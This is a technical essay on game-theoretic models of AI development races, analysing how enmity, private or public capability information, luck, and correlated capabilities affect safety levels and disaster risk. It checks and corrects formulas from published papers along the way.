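Teams at the cap need a separate check. If a fully safe team with capability x gave up ε of safety, this would reduce its payoff by ε in the cases it already wins. In the uniform race, its chance of winning would rise by a proportion ε(n − 1)/x, and each extra win would be worth e. The cut doesn't benefit the team if x is at least e(n − 1), which holds for every team at the cap because each has a capability of at least e(n − 1) + 1.

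No other symmetric pure equilibrium exists if enmity is positive. If a range of teams shared a score, the most capable of them would gain by raising its score slightly, because its success would be safer than that of the rivals it tied with. If there were a gap in the scores, the team just above it could be a little safer and win just as often. Scores must therefore rise continuously, and only one such rule satisfies the first-order condition and keeps safety between 0 and 1.

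The proof also covers enmity below 1, where Athey's theorem for games won by the highest action does not apply directly. A modeller who can solve the first-order condition doesn't need an existence theorem here, because increasing differences are enough to verify the solution.

### When more capable teams are less safe

For a general distribution the first-order condition is (1 − s′(x)) · G(x) = e · s(x) · g(x). It says that the derivative of s(x) · G(x)ᵉ is G(x)ᵉ, so below the cap

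s(x) = (the integral of G(c)ᵉ for c from the lowest capability to x) / G(x)ᵉ.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, gives the same formula for a model that also includes luck. It checks the second derivative and confirms the resulting condition for uniform capabilities. This check again rules out only small deviations. The argument above makes the condition unnecessary when the highest score always wins.

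Safety rises with capability in the uniform race, but it need not under other distributions of capability. In a constructed example with two teams and enmity 1, the density of capability is 0.5 between 0 and 1, and 5 between 1 and 1.1. Each team therefore has a 50% chance of being in a narrow cluster at the top, as might happen if the leading developers had similar chips and methods.

| Capability | Chance of winning | Safety level | Score |
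|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.325 | 0.775 |

Between capabilities of 1 and 1.1, the score rises by 0.275, with 0.1 coming from extra capability and 0.175 from reduced safety. A small increase in score overtakes far more rivals inside the cluster than below it, so reducing safety is more worthwhile there. If the team with capability 1.1 kept its safety level at 0.5, it would win only about 62% of the time, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.325 to 0.31. The team that is sure to win therefore takes more risk than one with an even chance, even though strategies are pure and scores are monotone.

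Safety never falls as capability increases if the ratio f(x)/F(x) never rises, where f is the density of capability. This ratio compares the number of teams at a given capability with the number below it. It falls for uniform, normal and exponential distributions, but jumps from 1 to 10 at the edge of the cluster. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states become safer as their capabilities increase, which is right for the uniform capabilities they assume. In the earlier draft by Emery and colleagues, one proof for the general case treats the slope of the safety rule as never negative, but a later proposition lists this as a condition.

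A cluster can also invalidate the draft's rule for applying the cap, which uses the formula wherever it gives less than 1 and full safety everywhere else. Suppose half of all teams are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and the other half between 3 and 3.1, again with two teams and enmity 1. At a capability of 3.05 the formula gives 1.04, so the rule prescribes full safety. But if all nearby teams were fully safe, this team could raise its chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.80 by reducing its safety by 0.01. Its equilibrium safety level is 0.71. The modeller has to restart the first-order condition from a safety level of 1 at the capability where reducing safety becomes worthwhile, which is 3 here. If f(x)/F(x) never rises, the draft's rule is correct.

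### How likely a disaster is

The probability of a disaster is the average of 1 − s(x) over the capability of the winner. With two teams and capabilities uniform between 0 and 1, the winner's capability averages 2/3. At enmity 1 its safety level averages half of that, so the risk of disaster is 2/3. For n teams, Armstrong and colleagues obtain a risk of

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, and

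(en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

They compare this with two other cases. In the first, teams don't even know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level, µ/(en), or 1 if that is lower, and the risk is one minus this level. In the second case all capabilities are public, and the risk is

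1 − µ / (e(n + 1)),

plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ exceeds e. The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| Enmity | µ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if capabilities are private | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
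| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. At enmity 1 and µ = 1, for example, every team without this information chooses a safety level of 0.5. Once teams learn their own capabilities, only a team with the highest possible capability still chooses 0.5, and all the others choose lower levels to make up for being weaker.

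Armstrong and colleagues say that at enmity 1 private capabilities are safer than public ones, but their formulas show this only for µ above 1. For µ up to 1, the two risks are identical for any number of teams, because at enmity 1 the race is a first-price auction. In auction theory, this means that the winner's score on average equals the second-highest capability, so the winner's safety level on average equals the gap between the top two capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals that gap exactly, so the average is the same.

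As µ grows, the risk falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ when capabilities are private, but only to 1/µ when they are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. With public capabilities, the leader takes large risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are. For two teams, the formulas imply that public capabilities are riskier when

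µ > ((e + 1)² + e²) / (3e),

provided µ is at least e + 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube in place of the first square, which seems to be a slip. At enmity 0.5 the correct threshold is 1.67, while the printed version gives 2.42.

### Why lower enmity helps less when capabilities are private

Private capabilities are riskier than public ones when both enmity and µ are low. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in such races, and to keep it secret when capability matters more or enmity is higher. By their formula, with two teams and µ = 1, the risk falls to zero under public capabilities as enmity approaches zero, but only to 1/3 under private ones.

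The remaining risk comes from fear of less careful rivals. When enmity is close to zero, a team with capability 0.5 hardly minds losing to a safe rival. But with full safety, its score would be −0.5, and it would lose even to a rival with capability 0.1 and a safety level of about 0.1. It cuts its safety to about 0.5 to stay ahead of such rivals, and slightly stronger teams cut theirs to stay ahead of it. If enmity were exactly zero, full safety for everyone would be an equilibrium. Any positive enmity breaks that equilibrium because it gives the weakest teams a reason to reduce their safety, and stronger teams then reduce theirs in response.

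This limits policies that work by reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that an agreement under which the winner donates part of its profits to good causes changes behaviour in the same way as a reduction in enmity. If developers value the donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of 90% cuts enmity from 1 to 0.1. With two teams and µ = 1, the risk under the formulas above is then 0.10 when capabilities are public, down from 0.67, but 0.39 when they are private. This calculation assumes that both developers signed before learning their capabilities. Bova and colleagues do not analyse pledges made under private information, since a pledge might then reveal something about the developer that makes it.

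Secrecy about capabilities can also do harm by making a slower pace harder to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports this result for Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms choose how fast to advance.

### More teams

Adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are public. It also raises the risk when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, unless full safety is already the equilibrium. With private capabilities, the effect depends on µ. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.56 to 0.72. At µ = 4, the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 0.047 to 0.040. More rivals make each team less safe, but they also make a weak team less likely to win. In this example, the second effect is larger when µ is above about 3.8.

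Armstrong and colleagues write that at low capability more teams will certainly make things worse, but their formula has an exception when enmity is very low. As long as safety stays below the cap, adding a team to a race with n teams raises the risk only if e is above 1/(n² + n + 1), which is 1/7 for a third team. With enmity 0.1 and µ = 1, a third team lowers the risk from 0.39 to 0.375. The exception matters little in practice, since few people who worry about AI races think the competitors are nearly indifferent to who wins. For most values of enmity, the formula supports the paper's advice to encourage teams to merge when µ is low.

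### The objection to the winning rule

In this race a lead of any size guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because it requires developers to understand the research process perfectly. The earlier draft calls it extreme, along with the assumption that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on an online forum, explains how the rule creates a race to the bottom. Two players with equal resources divide them between safety and capabilities, and the one that spends more on capabilities wins. A player that is about to lose can win by spending slightly more than its rival. The loss of safety is tiny and the gain from winning is not, so the move pays at almost any level of risk. The post then lets the chance of winning vary smoothly, and finds that a player should move resources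 from safety to capabilities only if

(relative fall in the chance of a safe outcome) / (relative rise in the chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

The private-capability race satisfies this condition with equality. Giving up a small amount ε of safety lowers the chance of a safe outcome by a proportion ε/s and raises the chance of winning by a proportion ε·h(k)/H(k). The rivals it overtakes are as safe as the team itself, so the relative loss is e. Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives s = H(k) / (e·h(k)), which is the first-order condition in another form. A team doesn't know what score it has to beat, so its chance of winning rises smoothly with its score even though the winning rule is abrupt. The post similarly describes uncertainty about others' capabilities as acting somewhat like uncertainty about who will win.

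A reader's comment under the post goes further and argues that anything that smooths the race, such as hiding capabilities, will probably make it safer. In the table above, however, when enmity is 0.5 and µ = 1, keeping capabilities private smooths the race but raises the risk from 0.42 to 0.56. Hiding capabilities removes the sharp incentive to overtake a close rival, but it also prevents teams from learning that they are far enough apart to be safe.

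Hidden capabilities smooth the race only if they might differ substantially. At µ = 0.1, two teams with enmity 1 know that they are almost equal in capability, and the risk of disaster is 97%. The objection is strongest here, because a little luck in research could easily outweigh such small differences in score. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues say their results could be of practical use if they persist in more realistic models.

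## Safety races in which luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues answer the objection to the winning rule by adding luck to the race. Each of the two states has a random draw added to its score, and the higher total wins. Under the distribution chosen for the draws, a state with score k beats one with score k′ with the probability P given in the first section. Decisiveness, m, is large when luck is small. The two draws differ by more than 0.27 points in half of all races at m = 4, and by more than 0.11 at m = 10.

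Decisiveness can change as a field matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the early work on the atomic bomb, when estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could say how much closer another year of funding would bring them to a bomb, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily in secret. The case fits the model, but the war also raised enmity, which would have had the same effect.

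### A pure equilibrium at every finite decisiveness

Let H(k) now be a developer's chance of winning with score k, averaged over the rival's capability and luck. If capabilities are independent, the derivative of the payoff with respect to x is H(k), as in the race without luck. Luck makes H rise smoothly with k, so the payoff still has increasing differences whatever the rival does.

Luck also removes the difficulty with ties. A slightly higher score raises the chance of winning only slightly, so payoffs are continuous. Athey's theorem for a continuum of actions then applies directly, once the modeller penalises infeasible scores as before. A monotone pure equilibrium therefore exists for every finite m, every level of enmity and every distribution of capability with a density. Because the two developers are alike, the fixed-point argument also works when both follow the same rule, so a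 symmetric equilibrium exists. Neither result requires solving for the safety level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues correctly state as a lemma that scores strictly increase with capability in any equilibrium. Suppose developers with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 chose the same score. Neither would choose zero safety, since a win would then be worthless. If the weaker developer cannot gain from a slightly higher score, the stronger one can, because each extra win gives it 0.1 more safety than it gives the weaker one. The stronger developer would therefore choose a higher score.

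In their second proposition, they claim that the race has exactly one symmetric pure equilibrium and give a formula for it. The argument above confirms that such an equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one, and the formula is wrong.

### Testing the published formula

Let N(c) be the probability that a rival's capability plus luck is below c. The published safety level is

s(x) = (the integral of N(c)ᵉ for c from minus infinity to x) / N(x)ᵉ,

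or 1 if that is lower. It is the formula from the previous section with N in place of F.

A rival with capability x′ has the score k(x′), and luck is then added to that score. The proof in the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues instead adds luck to the capability and applies the rule k to the sum. Suppose k(x) = x/2, the rival's capability is 0.5 and its luck is 0.2. The rival's total is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, but the proof uses half of 0.7, which is 0.35. The two calculations agree only if there is no luck or if every developer chooses the same safety level, so that a point of capability always adds a point of score.

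A calculation that is in neither paper shows the size of the error. It uses m = 10, enmity 1, capabilities uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a developer with capability 0.5.

1. By symmetry N(0.5) is 0.5, and the integral of N up to 0.5 is 0.1413. The formula therefore gives a safety level of 0.283.
2. If the rival follows the formula, its score runs from −0.12 at capability 0 to 0.45 at capability 1. Averaged over these scores, the developer wins 51% of the time with a safety level of 0.283.
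3. An extra 0.01 of safety is worth 0.0051 in the races the developer still wins. It lowers the chance of winning by 0.0158, which costs 0.0045.

The developer gains by being safer, and its best reply is a safety level of about 0.305. This raises its expected payoff by only about half a percent, so at this decisiveness the formula is a fair approximation for a developer in the middle of the range.

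A second test assumes that everyone is fully safe, so it needs no numerical solution for the rival's behaviour. It sets m = 1.5 and enmity to 0.9, with capabilities uniform between 0 and 1.44. The weakest developer, with capability 0, then wins 27% of the time. If it gave up a small amount ε of safety, it would lose 0.270ε in the races it already wins and gain 0.248ε from extra wins, so it stays fully safe. Stronger developers have even less reason to cut safety. Larger cuts do not help either, because the logarithm of the gain from competing is concave in the safety level. Full safety for everyone is therefore a symmetric equilibrium, but the formula gives the weakest developer a safety level of 0.89.

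The table compares the formula with equilibria found by starting with a rule and repeatedly replacing it with its best reply until the rule stopped changing. The calculation used five to nine capability levels, so the last digit is approximate.

| Race | Weakest developer's safety | Middle | Strongest | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 10, e = 1, µ = 1: formula | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
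| m = 10, e = 1, µ = 1: equilibrium | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| m = 4, e = 0.9, µ = 1.44: formula | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| m = 4, e = 0.9, µ = 1.44: equilibrium | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The error grows as luck becomes more important. At m = 4 the formula overstates the risk of disaster by more than half.

When no developer knows its own capability, everyone chooses the same safety level and the substitution is harmless. The journal article's formula for that case,

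s = µ / (2e · (N(µ) − N(0))), or 1 if that is lower,

is correct. It replaces a version in the draft that counted luck twice.

### Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities

The main finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues is that public capabilities are safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. With enmity 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, they report that the order switches at about m = 6. The draft gives figures on either side. At m = 4 the winner's expected safety is 0.639 with private capabilities and 0.689 with public ones, and at m = 7 it is 0.555 and 0.530. (The draft's text gives enmity as 0.2 for these figures, but the formula reproduces 0.639 only with the 0.9 used in its graph.)

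Only the figures for private capabilities depend on the faulty formula. When capabilities are public, each developer faces a known rival, so the first-order conditions can be solved directly. A separate calculation of the public figure for m = 4 again gives 0.69. The corrected private figure is about 0.77, so the disaster risk at m = 4 is lower when capabilities are private (about 0.23) than when they are public (0.31).

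At lower decisiveness, the correction matters because full safety is harder to sustain when capabilities are public. Two developers who know each other's capabilities both stay fully safe only if neither gains by cutting safety against that particular rival. If this holds for every possible pair, it also holds on average, so developers that don't know their rival's capability stay fully safe too. The reverse is not true. At m = 1.5, nobody cuts safety when capabilities are private, but when they are public, the weaker developer cuts safety whenever the gap exceeds 0.70, which happens in about a quarter of races. The resulting risk is above zero but below half a percent.

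Private capabilities are therefore safer at m = 1.5 and m = 4, and also at m = 7 according to the draft's figures. The two risks converge as m grows without limit. In that limit, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give 0.495 for both at these parameters, and Emery-Xu and colleagues mark them as equal on a graph in their August 2023 manuscript. The calculations above don't cover every value of m, but they remove the evidence for a switch at m = 6.

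The paper's explanation, that developers who learn they are far apart will compete less, is true only of the leader. A laggard that knows it is far behind has little to lose by cutting safety, since it would rarely have won anyway. At m = 4 with public capabilities, two equal developers each choose a safety level of 0.56. At the largest possible gap, the leader is fully safe and the laggard chooses 0.36. The laggard wins only 4% of those races, so most of the risk comes from races between close rivals.

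Public capabilities can still be safer in other races. With enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, they were safer in the race without luck, so they must also be safer when luck is small enough. In that case, public capabilities help because the race is decisive, which is the opposite of the published pattern.

Luck does prevent the extreme race to the bottom between developers that know they are equal. Each chooses a safety level of

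s = 2 / (em), or 1 if that is lower.

With enmity 0.9, this means full safety up to m = 2.2 and safety of 0.22 at m = 10. Without luck, safety would be zero. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use this result to explain why leading AI laboratories published capability results and still invested in safety. That explanation does not rely on the faulty formula, but their advice to reveal capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology does. They also warn readers not to put too much weight on any one model, including their own.

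The historical cases in the journal article don't settle the question. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile race of the 1950s with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built over 1,000 missiles by 1965. Under the treaty, most states that know they are behind do not race. The comparison suggests that a false belief about a gap can be dangerous. But the treaty also offered technology in exchange for restraint and threatened retaliation against states that broke it, so the cases differed in more than knowledge of the gap.

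### When the loser can also cause a disaster

A developer that loses the race may still have run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by giving the winner's safety level a weight g and the loser's a weight 1 − g. If a developer with safety s beats one with safety s′, the chance of avoiding disaster is gs + (1 − g)s′.

A developer's own safety now matters whether it wins or loses. An extra unit is worth g if it wins. If it loses, the unit is worth (1 − e)(1 − g), because its safety has a smaller weight and it values the rival's success at only 1 − e. At a given score, extra capability means extra safety, so the derivative of the payoff with respect to x is

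(1 − e)(1 − g) + [g − (1 − e)(1 − g)] · H(k).

This rises with the score if the bracket is positive. The payoff therefore has increasing differences when

g ≥ (1 − e)(1 − g),

which means that safety is worth at least as much to a winner as to a loser. The existence argument then goes through unchanged. The same bracket appears in the published formula for this version of the race, as the denominator of an exponent. The journal article considers only values of g from 0.5 to 1, and all of them satisfy the condition.

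The condition fails when the loser causes most of the risk and enmity is low. With enmity 0.2, it fails for g below 0.44. A more capable developer would then prefer a lower score, because its extra safety is worth more if it loses. But its range of available scores still moves up with capability. These effects oppose each other, so the argument no longer shows that scores rise with capability, or that they fall.

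A pure equilibrium still exists if scores come in finite steps, though it may not be monotone. The game has a mixed equilibrium, and a rival's expected payoff depends on a developer's strategy only through how often the developer chooses each score and its average capability when it does. Because no single capability has positive probability, a theorem of Aleksei Lyapunov guarantees a pure strategy with the same frequencies and averages, using only scores that were already best replies. *Behavioral Mechanism Design* (2014) also goes from mixed to pure strategies, in contests that award prizes by rank. It uses Milgrom and Weber's theorem to obtain a symmetric mixed equilibrium, then shows that almost every type in it already chooses a single action.

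Sharing responsibility makes developers less careful. When neither developer knows either capability, the equilibrium safety level is the earlier level multiplied by g + (1 − g)(1 − e), up to the cap. At m = 10, enmity 1 and µ = 1, safety falls from 0.58 when only the winner's safety matters (g = 1) to 0.29 when both developers' safety matters equally (g = 0.5). With private capabilities and no luck, a developer with capability x at enmity 1 chooses a safety level of gx/(1 + g), which is half its capability at g = 1 and a third at g = 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to the underprovision of a public good, since each developer bears the full burden of its own precaution while its rival gets part of the benefit.

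When enmity is below 1, the weakest developers have a reason to become safer, because their precautions matter even if they will almost certainly lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the most dangerous developers are then those of moderately high capability, who also win more often. In their simulations with enmity 0.9, risk rises in all three information scenarios as g falls from 1 to 0.5. The curves for private information use a formula with the error described earlier, so their levels are unreliable. The forum summary recommends that policymakers worried about losers' technology focus on the more capable developers rather than the weakest.

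### Luck in races with sunk spending

Economists have studied luck mostly in contests where even the losers pay. The standard model is the *Tullock contest*, in which a developer's odds of winning are the ratio of its spending to its rival's, raised to the power m. This is the contest from the first section, which has no pure equilibrium at m = 3 when no information is private.

The results for private information mostly concern low values of m. According to Emery and colleagues, Ezra Einy and co-authors published conditions for a pure equilibrium in 2015, and Christian Ewerhart and Federico Quartieri published conditions for it to be unique in 2020. *Continuous Behavioural Function Equilibria and Approximation Schemes in Bayesian Games* (2017) describes earlier work in which Mark Fey studied two players with private costs, and Ewerhart then proved that there is exactly one pure equilibrium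 when extra spending has diminishing returns, whether costs or values are private. According to *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022), researchers had established pure equilibria with independent private values only for m up to 1, and for higher m had established only equilibria in which players may randomise. Even for m up to 1 there was no explicit solution, so the paper reports numerically computed strategies, including some for m = 1.5.

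Proving that an equilibrium exists is difficult for two reasons. When m exceeds 1, the chance of winning is convex at low levels of spending, so the usual proofs based on concave payoffs fail. Payoffs are also discontinuous at the point where both players spend nothing, because either player could then win for certain by spending any positive amount.

Single crossing avoids the first problem, because the payoff has increasing differences for every m, as in the all-pay races without luck. The second problem disappears if spending comes in steps or if every entrant must spend a minimum amount. In either case, Athey's theorems give a monotone pure equilibrium for any finite m, including m = 3, if values are independent and have a density. A race model can therefore have a pure equilibrium when values are private even though it has none when the same values are public. It may also have several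 pure equilibria when values are private.

A modeller who wants an explicit solution can change the winning rule. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, use a cubic polynomial in the two spending levels, cut off at 0 and 1. In one simple case of their model, a developer that spends b against B wins with probability

1/2 + (b − B)(1 − b)(1 − B).

Let each developer have a private cost c per unit of spending. The gain from a little more spending, averaged over the rival's possible choices, depends only on the rival's mean spending and mean squared spending. Setting it equal to c gives

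b = (1 − c − mean of B²) / (2(1 − mean of B)).

Spending is therefore linear in cost. If costs are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, solving for the two means gives b = 0.636 − 0.70c. The lowest-cost developer (c = 0.25) spends 0.46, and the highest-cost developer (c = 0.75) spends 0.11. Average spending is 0.286, slightly less than the 0.293 that each developer would spend if both were known to have a cost of 0.5.

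Sorokin and Matros prove that such a straight-line equilibrium is the only symmetric one when spending can take any value, even a negative one, and probabilities are not cut off at 0 and 1. If the leader's spending strongly reduces the effect of the laggard's, the line prescribes negative spending for high-cost developers. When spending cannot be negative, those developers drop out in equilibrium and the rest follow a different line. Cutting off probabilities can also create profitable deviations that the formula does not account for, and Sorokin and Matros give separate conditions that exclude them. In the example above, no equilibrium winning probability needs cutting off and spending more than 1 is never profitable, so the solution holds in the actual contest.

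## Sunk spending and correlated capabilities

When the highest spender wins and no developer gets its money back, an equilibrium in which more capable developers spend more always exists if capabilities are independent, but may not exist if they are correlated. Developers that use the same published methods, buy from the same chip suppliers and hire each other's staff probably have correlated capabilities. A developer with a strong internal result then has reason to think that its rival has one too, so winning looks both more valuable and harder.

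### Independent capabilities

Suppose winning is worth x to a developer with capability x, and n developers draw their capabilities independently. As before, G(x) is the probability that every rival is less capable than x, and g is its density. For an increasing spending rule β, the first-order condition from the uniform race becomes β′(x) = x · g(x). The lowest type spends nothing, so

β(x) = the integral of t · g(t) for t from the lowest capability to x.

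The payoff from spending like type z changes at the rate (x − z) · g(z), as in the safety race, so this rule is an equilibrium.

If capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, β(x) = (n − 1)xⁿ/n, which is x²/2 for two developers, as in the first section. Going from two developers to five cuts spending from 0.125 to 0.025 for a developer with capability 0.5, and raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 for a developer with capability 1. Expected total spending doubles from 1/3 to 2/3.

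The same solution works when capability makes spending more productive, even if compute has diminishing returns. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models contests made up of several all-pay battles, in which a player's output can be any increasing function of ability times spending. Only the ranking of outputs decides a battle, so the player with the highest product of ability and spending wins, whatever the function. Higher ability therefore acts like a higher value of winning, as in the first section. With a prize of 1 and two developers whose capabilities are uniformly distributed, a developer with capability x spends x/2, so the product is x²/2. Doubling the prize doubles everyone's spending and leaves the chances of winning unchanged.

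Two developers may also draw their capabilities from different distributions. *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (Ding, 2026) gives formulas for the unique equilibrium in that case. The method finds which type of developer A spends the same amount as a given type of developer B. For each type, an average of 1/value is calculated over all of that developer's possible types, with zero in place of 1/value for every type that is not above the one in question. Two types that spend the same amount have equal averages.

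As an invented example, suppose winning is worth between 1 and 2 to A and between 2 and 3 to B, with uniform distributions. The averages for types a and b are ln(2/a) and ln(3/b), which are equal when b = 1.5a. A therefore spends as much as a B that values winning 1.5 times as much. B's lowest type, b = 2, matches a = 4/3, so A spends nothing when its value is below 4/3, which happens a third of the time. When its value is higher, A spends 0.75a² − 4/3. B spends b²/3 − 4/3. Each developer's spending rises with its own value, but A wins a third of the races even though B always values winning more.

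Ding also shows that weakening one of two identical developers lowers expected total spending, while slightly strengthening one may raise or lower it. These results require the developers' capabilities to be independent.

### When strength is also bad news

Affiliation, the strong form of positive correlation mentioned earlier, has a precise definition. For two developers with joint density f, it means that for any capabilities x′ > x and y′ > y,

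f(x′, y′) · f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y) · f(x, y′).

Pairs in which both developers are strong or both are weak carry at least as much weight as mismatched pairs. Independence gives equality.

Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, found a condition under which the monotone equilibrium survives affiliation. Let f(y | x) be the density of the best rival's capability y, given a developer's own capability x. The first-order condition now gives

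β(x) = the integral of t · f(t | t) for t from the lowest capability to x.

A developer with capability x that spends like type z expects

the integral of x · f(y | x) − y · f(y | y) for y from the lowest capability to z.

The first term is what the developer gains by overtaking rivals of capability y. The second is the spending this takes, which is just enough to make a developer with capability y indifferent. Krishna and Morgan require

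x · f(y | x) to increase with x for every y.

The integrand is then positive for rivals weaker than x and negative for stronger ones, so spending β(x) is best. If the prize also depends on what rivals know, its expected value given x and y replaces x in front of the density.

The condition is that a 1% rise in a developer's capability must not lower the density of any rival type by 1% or more. Krishna and Morgan give the joint density (4/5)(1 + xy) as an example of affiliation mild enough to meet it. For this density, their formula gives spending of about 0.12 at capability 0.5 and 0.56 at capability 1.

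Krishna and Morgan's condition is sufficient but not necessary for the formula to be an equilibrium. The formula is an equilibrium whenever the integral above is highest at z = x for every capability x, which a modeller can check numerically. A quicker test can rule the formula out by checking whether any developer would spend more than it values winning against an equally capable rival. No developer does so under Krishna and Morgan's condition.

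The formula fails this test badly when private estimates are accurate. Rentschler and Turocy (2015), in *Two-bidder all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations, including the highly competitive case*, mention a setting, familiar from auction research, in which a prize is worth the same unknown amount to both bidders and each sees a signal close to it. Athey had noted that single crossing fails there in all-pay auctions. In an invented example, the prize is worth between 1 and 2, and each developer's signal is uniformly distributed within 0.1 of the prize's value. For a signal x between 1.1 and 1.9, the density of meeting a rival with the same signal is 5, so spending rises at the rate 5x. Spending therefore increases by 2.6 between signals of 1.1 and 1.5, and a developer with a signal of 1.5 would spend at least 2.6 on a prize it knows is worth at most 1.6.

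### Two values that tend to match

Siegel (2014), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with interdependent valuations*, studied two players with finitely many types, which may be correlated. There is exactly one equilibrium if, for every rival type, the value of winning times the probability of meeting that rival type rises strictly with a player's own type. This is Rentschler and Turocy's statement of Siegel's condition. Each type randomises over a range of spending, because an equally strong rival could narrowly beat any fixed amount. The ranges of higher types lie above those of lower types.

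Rentschler and Turocy illustrate the condition with two possible values. Suppose winning is worth 2 to a strong developer and 1 to a weak one. Each developer is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the two are the same type with probability r. The table gives the value of winning times the probability of facing each type of rival.

| Developer | Weak rival | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2(1 − r) | 2r |
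| Weak | r | 1 − r |

The strong developer's figure must exceed the weak developer's in both columns. Against a weak rival, this requires 2(1 − r) > r, so r must be below 2/3. Against a strong rival, r must be above 1/3, a condition that can fail only when capabilities are negatively correlated. At r = 2/3, ordered spending is still an equilibrium, but the strong developer gains nothing from it.

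If spending is ordered, weak developers spread their spending evenly between 0 and r, and expect to break even. Strong developers spread theirs evenly between r and 3r. A strong developer that spends r beats every weak rival and no strong one, so it expects

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r,

and it expects the same from any other amount in its range. At r = 0.6 this is a gain of 0.2.

At r = 0.8, a strong developer would lose 0.4 on average. It would have to spend between 0.8 and 2.4. If it spends 0.8, it wins only a fifth of the time, for an expected prize of 0.4, and if it spends 2.4, it always wins a prize worth 2. It would do better to spend nothing. A weak developer that spends 0.8 wins four times out of five and breaks even. Raising spending from 0 to 0.8 is therefore just worthwhile for the weak developer but not for the strong one, so Athey's single-crossing condition fails.

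The strong developer values winning twice as much as the weak one, so ordered spending requires its chance of meeting a weak rival to be at least half the weak developer's. At r = 0.8, its chance is only a quarter of the weak developer's. The limit on r is lower when developers are closer in strength. If winning is worth 1.2 to the strong developer and 1 to the weak one, ordered spending fails once r exceeds 0.55. If it is worth 10 and 1, the limit is 0.91. Races between similar developers with similar methods are therefore the least likely to have a monotone equilibrium.

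Extra rivals can also break the order even if the correlation between any two developers stays the same. The following extension of the example comes from neither paper. Suppose nobody knows whether a published training method will scale well. If it does, each developer is strong with probability 0.72, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.28. The two cases are equally likely, and developers' strengths are independent within each case, so any two developers have the same strength with probability of about 0.6.

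| Developers | Chance that all rivals are weak, for a strong developer | The same for a weak developer | Strong developer's payoff if spending is ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.04 |

Two developers can sustain ordered spending, but four cannot, because each additional rival makes a strong developer less confident that all its rivals are weak.

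### Why winner-pay races escape

The same correlation does no harm in a safety race with enmity 1, where the payoff is the developer's safety level times its chance of winning. A higher score is worthwhile if the chance of winning rises by a larger proportion than safety falls. In an all-pay race the extra spending is a fixed sum, so the choice depends on the absolute rise in the chance of winning.

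Suppose r = 0.8 and a developer currently beats half of all weak rivals and no strong ones, but could raise its score enough to beat all the weak ones. Raising its score would double its chance of winning whether it is weak (from 0.4 to 0.8) or strong (from 0.1 to 0.2). A strong developer starts with more safety, so it gives up a smaller proportion of it and has more reason to raise its score. If the move instead required 0.3 in sunk spending, the weak developer would gain 0.1 and the strong one would lose 0.1.

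The general fact behind this, which Krishna and Morgan state, is that under affiliation the ratio of f(y | x) to the probability that the best rival is below y does not fall as x rises. A more capable developer therefore gains proportionally at least as much from overtaking slightly stronger rivals. This makes the payoff log-supermodular, so single crossing holds.

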